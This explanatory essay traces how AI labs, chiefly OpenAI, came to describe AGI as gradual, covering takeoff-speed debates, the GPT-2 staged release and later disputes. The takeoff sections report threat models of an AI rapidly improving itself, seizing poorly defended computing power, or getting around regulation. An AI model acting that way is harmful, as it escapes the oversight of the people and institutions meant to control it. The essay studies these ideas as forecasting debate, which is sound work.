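# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came to describe AGI as a gradual process

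## What "continuous" and "discontinuous" mean when said of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all aim to build it or something close to it, though each defines the goal differently and Anthropic prefers another name. Between 2018 and 2026 their leaders increasingly described its arrival as steady progress, with no single moment at which everyone would recognise it. Observers disagree about why. The leaders may have learned from the systems they were building, found that describing progress as gradual was better for business, or adapted their words to their audience. Critics also dispute whether OpenAI ever held the view it says it has abandoned.

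Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this vocabulary developed, sets the end point higher, at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation.

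People who describe AGI as discontinuous expect it to arrive as a distinct event, with a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Those who describe it as continuous expect it to be a point or a stretch in a series of steadily improving systems. People were arguing about this before any of the three companies existed.

### The older dispute

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic account of a sudden jump in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.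 Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reprints the passage, including Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The forecast failed, but people still mean this loop when they talk about recursive self-improvement. Good's reasoning leaves out how fast the loop would run. If each generation of machines took twenty years to design the next, the loop would still work as he described, but it would be too slow to call an explosion.

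Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted a long exchange of blog posts on this question from late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that the change would be fast. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved technology, but in both cases whatever was doing the improving stayed much the same. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would change the thing doing the improving. Yudkowsky expected that either each improvement would yield too little further improvement and the process would peter out, or it would yield enough and the process would run away ("foom"). A smooth and moderate climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. He also argued that a slowly improving AI might speed itself up by seizing a great deal of badly defended computing power. And he took the short evolutionary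 distance between chimpanzees and humans as weak evidence that a few final changes to a mind can make it vastly more capable.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, answered with an example from the history of tools. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team was as well placed as any group has been to improve its own tools faster and faster until it left everyone else behind, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it didn't pull ahead because most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason why a single AI, or a small team of AIs, would be different.

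Yudkowsky also described what evidence would weaken or refute his analysis. If programmers smoothly improved an AI to average human ability by their own efforts, with the AI contributing little, that would count against his analysis to some degree. If the AI then kept improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human, and still gained no insight into its own workings, his analysis would be wrong. The language models of the 2020s, which engineers improved release by release, look a good deal like the first scenario. The second concerns systems that can do AI research as well as people can, and evidence about those has only begun to come in.

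The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a much larger audience. Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives a scale of this kind, on which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days. A two-year transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would be much too slow to count as fast on that scale. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

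### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, used economic growth as the measure instead. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which means it grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In Christiano's "slow" case, the world economy therefore grows six or seven times as fast as it does today, and then speeds up again.

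Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody usually builds it first, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world before the strongest ones arrived, and a slow takeoff would bring large effects sooner than a fast one would. He thought the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI would likely be years, rather than months or decades. He also thought the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

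Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a conversation in which Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage. He agreed that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that much follows from this. He pointed out that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before a critical one did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew a little worse. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment.

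Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example in his essay by arguing that evolution was never selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers are, so usefulness should rise more evenly in AI than it did among primates. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, since nobody had shown how a given amount of technical progress translates into effects on the world. He seems right that a nearly complete design need not have nearly the impact of a complete one. But that shows only that an abrupt result is possible. His confidence that one was coming depended partly on further beliefs about how general intelligence works, which Christiano did not share.

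### Four claims under one word

By 2021, then, both sides could accept that the underlying technology moves in small steps while disagreeing about nearly everything that matters to a bystander. The word "continuous" is too loose to hold the dispute. Said of AGI, it can mean any of four things:

1. Capability rises smoothly with inputs. More computing power, data or research effort brings a corresponding improvement, of the sort that the regularities known as scaling laws describe.
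2. Progress is slow in calendar time. There are years, perhaps decades, in which to notice and respond.
3. AGI has no sharp defining line. No test or date separates the last system that falls short from the first that qualifies.
4. Society feels the effects gradually. Jobs, institutions and the balance of power between states shift at a pace that people can follow.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Smoothness and slowness are the easiest to separate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three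 years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The forecast has no sudden jumps, but a government that took two years to pass a law would miss most of the change. Progress can also be slow without being smooth, as when a field stands still for ten years, advances suddenly, and stands still again.

The lack of a clear line marking the arrival of AGI is the claim that sounds most reassuring, but it places no limit on how fast events move. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that British economic output followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can name the day industrialisation happened, yet it changed the world. Human evolution is a clearer example, because no first human was born to non-human parents, yet the consequences of human intelligence were sudden on the timescale of life on Earth. A company could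 likewise spend a year debating whether its newest system counts as AGI while that system takes over most of the work in a profession. People can also draw a sharp line across a smooth curve, as two parties to a contract do when they agree that a payment ends at a stated threshold.

Social effects can come slowly after a sudden technical advance, or suddenly while technical progress is gradual. Yudkowsky gave vaccines as an example of the slow case. He said researchers could already design one in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would change little. For the same reason, he expected regulation and habit to keep world output on its usual trend until an AI could get around them, at which point the trend would end abruptly. Someone looking only at output would see a gradual process until then.

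These distinctions affect how to read the companies' statements. A chart on which each model scores somewhat better than the one before supports the first claim. It can support the second only if its horizontal axis shows dates, and the fourth only with an account of how capability turns into effects. A speaker who goes from the chart to saying that society will have time to adapt has moved to a different claim.

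### Ten steps in a row

A simple calculation shows how a smooth cause can produce an abrupt result. Suppose a job, such as booking a complicated journey or finding and fixing a bug in a large program, has ten steps that must all go right. If an AI system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the job is *p*¹⁰.

| Reliability on each step | Success on the whole job |
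|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When the system's reliability on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, its success rate on the whole job rises more than fivefold. One more percentage point of reliability per step adds about 1.3 points to the job's success rate near 0.80, and more than 6 near 0.95.

Strictly speaking, even the second column rises smoothly, and the jump comes when somebody acts on the figures. A firm that will hand over the job only to a system that succeeds more than half the time would reject one with a reliability of 0.92, which completes the job 43% of the time. At 0.94 the figure is 54%, and the firm may switch every such job in the same month. For the employees who lose that work, the change is sudden even if the system improved gradually.

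The model is crude. Real systems can notice a mistake and go back to fix it, which makes long jobs easier than the formula implies, and real errors often share a cause, so the steps are not independent. Even allowing for this, how smooth progress looks depends partly on the measure used, a point central to the later dispute over so-called emergent abilities in language models. Someone could accurately present a system's progress as gradual by reporting its reliability per step, or raise an alarm about the same system by reporting how many jobs it completes.

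### Evidence, commerce or rhetoric

Suppose a company's leaders really stopped expecting AGI to arrive as a single event and began expecting it to arrive gradually. If evidence changed their minds, the change should follow a result that would have surprised someone who held the old view, and they should be able to name that result. They should also keep describing AGI as gradual even when that means conceding that some of the dangers are already here, or when announcing a historic breakthrough would help to raise money. And they should become less confident in the new view if measurements start to show jumps.

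If a commercial motive shaped how a company describes AGI, the timing of its descriptions would reflect that. When a contract ties money or rights to the arrival of AGI, the company has an interest in where the threshold is set and who sets it, and that interest changes whenever the parties renegotiate. Product sales create a related incentive, because a company that releases a new model every few months benefits when each release is seen as a modest step, safe enough to sell and useful for learning how to make the next one safe.

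If the change was rhetorical, the wording should depend more on the audience than on the date. The same person would describe AGI as a gradual process to legislators who might regulate the company and as a historic threshold to investors or recruits, within a few weeks and with no new result in between.

These tests are less conclusive than they look. A belief can be both profitable and true, so a motive for stating it doesn't show that it is false. Dates can also mislead, because a company that constantly releases products will make almost any statement within a few weeks of a launch. The most informative cases are those in which the explanations predict different things, such as a statement that hurts the speaker's interests. The explanation may also differ among the four claims. For example, a company could have good evidence that capability rises smoothly, say that AGI has no sharp line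 for contractual reasons, and say that society will have time to adapt only because it wants to reassure people.

Explaining why a company changed its view also requires showing that it did, with a dated statement of the older view from the years when the company supposedly held it. The company's later recollections are much weaker evidence, because a story about having learned from experience makes the company look good.

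## OpenAI's Charter and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018–2019

OpenAI published its Charter, a short set of principles, in April 2018, a little over two years after the company was founded. The Charter is the obvious place to look for OpenAI's statement of the older view of AGI.

### What OpenAI assumed about AGI in the Charter

OpenAI defined AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" sets a threshold on a quantity that can grow steadily. If AI systems outperformed people at 35% of the work (by value) in one year, 45% the next and 55% the year after, they would meet the definition in the third year without any sudden jump. OpenAI didn't say who would measure this, or whether to count jobs, tasks or wages, and those choices could move the date by years.

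The company's promise to its rivals depends much more on AGI arriving at a recognisable moment. OpenAI worried that the late stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires a way to tell whether a project has succeeded. OpenAI gave no way to decide, for example, whether a company whose systems wrote software better than any engineer was closer to AGI than one whose systems planned experiments better than any chemist.

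Still, the promise doesn't require a sudden jump to AGI, and it fits poorly with one because someone has to foresee AGI two years ahead and estimate its odds. Researchers can do that if current systems are a fair guide to the next ones. It would be far harder if, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008, AGI came from a program that rapidly improved itself.

Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI seems closer to the continuous view. It wrote that "AI will have broad societal impact before AGI" and that it wanted to provide public goods to help society "navigate the path to AGI". So in 2018 OpenAI expected AGI to have a threshold clear enough to plan around, but it expected large effects on society before anyone reached it. It called the timeline uncertain. It did not directly address whether capability rises smoothly with inputs, though it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources".

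### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Ten months later it had a system to which it could apply that prediction, GPT-2. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learned from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

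GPT-2's results were impressive for the time but uneven. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

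OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the parameter values needed to run it. The company feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it expected that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing, called the decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but gave no timetable for releasing the larger versions.

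OpenAI set the timetable as it went along. It initially gave slightly low parameter counts for the smaller versions and corrected them in August; the table lists both sets of figures.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | First stated as | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
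| 5 November | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The term "staged release" first appears in an update that OpenAI added to the announcement in May. It means publishing a family of models step by step, from smaller to larger, to give people time to assess each one and see what happens after its release. OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. In deciding on the May release, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would replicate the model, and what uses had already appeared. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to publish. MIT Technology Review described the May policy as a revision of the company's original stance.

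By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped to select the samples. Programs for detecting synthetic text had accuracy rates in the low to mid-90% range. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, because a less accurate one would miss too many fakes or wrongly flag too many human writers. The company said such findings made it more cautious. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless its partners' research or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it a reason not to. An accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language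 Models* (2019), says the intervals between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November. The Cornell researchers had by then asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that GPT-2 could be trained further to generate propaganda for each of four extremist ideologies. OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that it could not be aware of every threat. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so withholding this one no longer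 protected much. OpenAI said it had continued the staged release to give developers of future powerful models a complete test case.

Many researchers thought the staged release was unnecessary, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The absence of visible misuse suggests that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, but it doesn't prove the critics right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February, before anyone had studied detection or persuasion. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but also describes how easily it can fail. Stability AI tried something similar with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered access.

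### The dispute of March 2025

OpenAI returned to the GPT-2 decision in its 2025 essay *How we think about safety and alignment*, which said the company used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a world, it wrote, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and developers learn about safety by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its initial decision not to release GPT-2 as an example of this approach. The company linked its newer, continuous view to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

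Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly. He was one of the seven people who signed the February 2019 announcement and is listed first on the May update. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he praised most of the essay but said it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said that none of the caution had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

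The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's posts of February, August and November don't mention AGI, except where the February post quotes the Charter on publishing. The reasons they give concern spam, propaganda and impersonation, which a person could worry about while expecting any path to AGI or none. The credibility scores support him especially well, because OpenAI measured how people responded to the models and used the result to decide whether to publish the largest. In 2025 the company recommended something close to this as the lesson of the continuous view.

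His account slightly oversimplifies how the release came to be staged. In February OpenAI released a small model and promised further discussion, but it announced no stages. By November it was calling the sequence of releases its "original" plan. The release became incremental partly because the company adjusted it along the way.

OpenAI's version also has some support, because the company did treat GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal for models that did not yet exist. In February 2019 it said that its concerns might be at an early stage and would probably grow, and in November it completed the staged release largely for the benefit of people who would build stronger systems. But rehearsing on a weak system makes more sense if progress is continuous, because the next system will then resemble the present one and the lessons will carry over. Nine months spent measuring the credibility of fake news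 would be poor preparation for AGI that arrived in a sudden leap.

Jack Clark, who also signed the February announcement and later worked at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted at length in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark thought that people who forecast AI risks from a good understanding of the technology tend to be right about what will happen but are often wrong about its timing, scale and severity. He saw this as a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark, who was partly responsible for the caution, had therefore come to see it as a mistake of timing and degree. On that reading, OpenAI could be right that it was too careful with GPT-2 but wrong about the reason.

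Brundage's larger complaint was about how the company might use the story. He saw "a burden of proof being set up" in the passage, under which people would dismiss concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems, and said that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would ask what the company hoped to achieve by disparaging caution so one-sidedly.

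This goes too far as a description of OpenAI's stated policy. Later in the same essay, the company says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it tries to develop safeguards early. But Brundage was talking about one passage, and he has a point about it. In that passage, OpenAI picked a case in which the feared harm did not visibly occur, attributed the caution to a theory it had since dropped, and left out roughly six months of published testing between the May update and the final release. A reader who knew nothing else about GPT-2 would conclude that people withhold models because they misunderstand AGI.

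The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, made a similar defence of the original decision. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to release the full model at once, when nobody understood what effect it would have. It turned out to have almost no effect, but in his view the purpose of iterative deployment is to test guesses about a system's effects while one can still turn it off. This only partly describes GPT-2, because OpenAI could withhold the larger versions at each stage but could not recall weights it had already published.

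OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from *Fortune*, which published Nolan's article, and Brundage declined to add anything. The essay seems to have changed. The text that thezvi copied says that OpenAI "didn't release the model" and refers to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The later text has "initially didn't release" and "outsized caution", and Nolan was already quoting the second phrase on 7 March 2025. If OpenAI edited the essay in response to criticism, it corrected the impression that it had never released GPT-2 but kept its claim about why it had held the model back.

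### What the founders expected

Two of OpenAI's leaders looked back on the company's early years in September 2026, within days of the launch of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, co-founder Greg Brockman, discussing how people define AGI, recalled that he and his colleagues had at first imagined "this point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI". He said that it hadn't played out like that at all, and that AGI had become an almost blurry thing.

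Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that computing power drives progress in machine intelligence, and that OpenAI "deeply internalized this around 2017", after seeing consistent returns to scaling across several projects. He listed programs that learned by playing against themselves, work on robotics, and an early kind of language model that led to the GPT series. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned for, and concentrated its research on a few directions that could use it.

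Pachocki's recollection is about how capability responds to inputs, while Brockman's is about whether people would agree on a line. Someone can expect both steady improvement and an unmistakable moment. Runners lowered the mile record by small amounts for decades, yet everyone agrees that Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes on 6 May 1954. They agree because races were timed and people had been waiting for someone to break four minutes.

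AGI has neither, and Pachocki's essay suggests why that became a problem. He argues that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that as AI passes people on one kind of ability after another, it becomes harder to say how capable it is. If the founders expected these abilities to reach human level at about the same time, steady scaling would have led them to a date for AGI that most observers could accept. But if a model writes good essays years before it can reliably use a computer, observers will date AGI by whichever skill they care about. Neither man offers this explanation, but it would explain why AGI no longer has a clear moment of arrival, even if no one was wrong about scaling.

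Brockman's "beginning" is presumably 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI, and Pachocki's lesson came two years later. But OpenAI cannot simply have replaced one expectation with the other in 2017, because it wrote the two-year trigger into the Charter in spring 2018.

Both men were recalling events from long before, but what OpenAI published at the time supports their accounts. The trigger supports Brockman's. The Charter's remark about substantial resources supports Pachocki's, as does, more directly, the GPT-2 announcement, in which OpenAI expected performance on language tasks to improve "with more compute and data". By February 2019, OpenAI was publicly predicting the kind of smooth gains it later associated with its changed view.

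Neither recollection confirms the stronger claim in the 2025 essay. Brockman remembered expecting people to agree on when AGI had arrived, which doesn't imply that he expected AI to solve only toy problems before then. In 2018 OpenAI had written that AI would affect society broadly before AGI. Neither man connected the founders' expectations with the decision to hold back GPT-2. Brundage spoke more directly about that decision.

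Without an agreed point at which AGI arrives, the Charter's promise to step aside for a rival close to building it is also hard to apply. People who cannot agree whether AGI has arrived are unlikely to agree that a rival is two years away from it. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a rival, though by then the company also had strong commercial reasons to keep competing.

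## "Planning for AGI and Beyond" and Altman's statements of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI published the continuous view two years before its 2025 essay. On 24 February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, the company posted *Planning for AGI and beyond* by Sam Altman, its chief executive. OpenAI wrote that "the first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that progress would probably continue from there. If the company abandoned a discontinuous view, it had done so by then.

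### What OpenAI forecast and what it preferred

Altman's post described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". It is harder to tell when a system meets this description than when it passes the Charter's threshold, so the new wording suited the view that AGI has no sharp line.

OpenAI's main argument for a gradual transition was that it would allow learning along the way. It wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so it preferred iterative deployment to planning everything in advance. People would experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and governments would have time to regulate "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped this would minimise situations in which developers get only one chance to do something right.

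The table sorts the post's main statements by the sense of "continuous" that each one concerns.

| What OpenAI wrote in 2023 | Sense of "continuous" | Forecast or preference |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI will be one point on a continuum | AGI has no sharp defining line | Firm forecast |
| Progress will probably continue past AGI, possibly at the rate of the past decade | Capability rises smoothly | Tentative forecast |
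| AGI that speeds up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly | Progress is slow in calendar time | Forecast that it may not be |
| Short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination | Progress is slow in calendar time, once AGI exists | Preference of "many of us" |
| A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Society feels the effects gradually | Preference |

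Much of what sounds like the continuous view in "Planning for AGI and Beyond" is a hope. OpenAI thought a slow takeoff would be safer but said takeoff could be slow or fast. It expected even a transition that began slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". The document therefore includes Good's idea of self-improving machines as well as placing AGI on a continuum.

OpenAI also said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides of releasing its models, such as empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, began to outweigh the benefits. It did not say how it would measure this or who would decide. It promised to become more cautious as AGI approached and to act as if the risks were existential. In 2023, then, OpenAI saw no conflict between describing AGI as part of a continuum and using "more caution than many users would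 like", but two years later it blamed its early caution on the view that AGI would be discontinuous.

A footnote to the post gives some idea of what had changed the company's expectations. Building AGI now seemed to require huge amounts of computing power, so the world would know who was attempting it. OpenAI also thought it less likely than it once had that AI agents would compete with one another and evolve intelligence in a way people couldn't really observe. Almost nobody, it added, had predicted so much progress from language models. This is good evidence that results changed minds at OpenAI, because the company named the results at the time. The unobserved agents come fairly close to the sudden arrival it later said it used to expect. But the footnote is about whether people could see AGI coming, and OpenAI did not write there that it had expected a jump.

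### The draft's reviewers and Scott Alexander

OpenAI thanked several outsiders for reviewing drafts, including Paul Christiano, whose arguments for slow takeoff the post partly echoes, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares later published his comments on the draft alongside the final text. He expected sharp changes that had almost nothing to do with how companies release their products, so he doubted that continuous deployment would smooth them out. He also suspected that the argument for continuous deployment was a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

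Altman kept his sentence about gradual transitions but changed other passages. The draft said that deploying weaker systems would "avoid" a scenario with only one chance to get it right, and he changed "avoid" to "minimize". Soares had complained that capabilities traditionally run far ahead of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Altman added a sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. Soares's overall impression was that Altman had reworded passages to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's own, without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

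Soares endorsed the sentence about the continuum. Someone who expects a sudden jump can agree with it, because a system could pass a point on the continuum in an afternoon, so OpenAI's clearest early statement of the continuous view committed the company to very little.

In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's post to a hypothetical statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He imagined an environmentalist asking whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which the threat becomes real. The question is awkward for OpenAI because a company that says AGI will be one point among many cannot also expect an obvious signal that the time for greater caution has come. OpenAI could answer that it meant to increase its caution gradually too, but it did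 not say how much caution any level of capability would require.

Alexander also argued that the case for gradual change didn't support what OpenAI was doing. He thought a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. He considered the company gradualist only in that it wasn't doing years of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

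Alexander guessed at two arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind, while admitting he hadn't asked. The first was that careful companies with a two-year lead should save that time for the period just before dangerous systems appear, when researchers would have something worth studying. The second was that rapid progress might bring an early, frightening but survivable accident, leaving more time to respond before the worst dangers. He was sceptical of both. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so there was no lead to save. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. The plan also needed companies that were racing now to show restraint later, just when their products were most valuable. He still welcomed the OpenAI post's support for independent audits and for public standards on when to stop training a model.

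### The compute-overhang argument

The post favoured short timelines, although people who worry about AI usually want more time. A month later, in Lex Fridman Podcast (2023), Altman again favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff, and said that fast takeoffs frightened him. He said people would look back on GPT-4 as "a very early AI" that was slow and buggy. Pirate Wires (2023) concluded from GPT-4's unusual rollout that he was trying to engineer a slow takeoff.

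OpenAI said it wanted AGI soon because companies might find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang. A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but that AI developers don't yet know how to use well. If the overhang is large, whoever discovers how to build AGI can scale it up at once instead of having to wait for more chips.

Suppose the first AGI needs one unit of computing power, a far more capable successor needs ten, and the world's supply doubles every two years. If developers build AGI when the world has two units, supply will take about four years and eight months to reach the ten units needed for the successor. If they build AGI ten years later, the world will already have 64 units, and they can start on the successor as soon as they can get the chips.

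The calculations assume that the successor always needs ten units. If a newly built AGI found a way to do with one unit what had taken ten, the shortage of chips would offer no protection. Alexander's reconstruction of the argument answers this by assuming that research done now uses up the easy gains in efficiency. Computing power, which grows "slowly and conspicuously", would then limit progress. But nobody knows how many easy gains remain, and an AI that does research better than people might find gains that people had missed.

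The trade may also not be worth making, since building AGI sooner gives up years of preparation. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz argue that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because takeoff is when the most relevant systems exist. They also list possible causes of a sudden increase in the supply of computing power, including advances in computing technology and a jump in the capital available to buy it. Regulation could also create an overhang. For instance, a ban on large training runs would let chips pile up until the ban ended.

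In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking such a jump in capital. He was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman's chip ambitions* described the venture, code-named Tigris, as an attempt to add another major company to an industry prone to bottlenecks. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, predicted that Altman wouldn't raise the full amount, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. He thought the plan contradicted what Altman had written less than a year earlier, because cheaper computing power would speed up AI without necessarily improving understanding of it, and would enlarge the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about.

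Lovely also pointed out that two of the draft's reviewers, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the board members who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He didn't think any single incident explained the dismissal, but said he would be surprised if the chip plans had not increased tensions.

He asked Altman to say so if he had changed his mind about overhangs. The following month, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), Altman predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. That would be a good reason to want more chips, but it isn't evidence that takeoff would stay slow once the world had them.

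A better defense of Altman would be that an overhang consists of *unused* capacity. If developers immediately put every new chip to work on the largest models of the day, capability rises along with supply, and they can look for problems at each step. Chip factories also take years to build, so the extra supply would not all arrive at once. This argument has some force, but owners can move chips from one job to another. A company using a million chips to answer customers' questions could switch many of them to a newly discovered method within weeks, so the total supply matters even when no chip is idle.

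Lovely's charge of inconsistency needs some qualification, because OpenAI had attributed the preference for short timelines to "many of us", which is weaker than a company policy, and the reported sum may never have been realistic. Still, the overhang argument had supported building AGI quickly, which OpenAI wanted to do anyway. Altman reportedly tried to expand the supply of chips even though the same argument was a reason not to.

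### The five levels of July 2024

OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale of progress at a staff meeting on 9 July 2024. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024) reported that the company planned to share the scale with investors and others. The level names below come from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), and some of the details come from PYMNTS.

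| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

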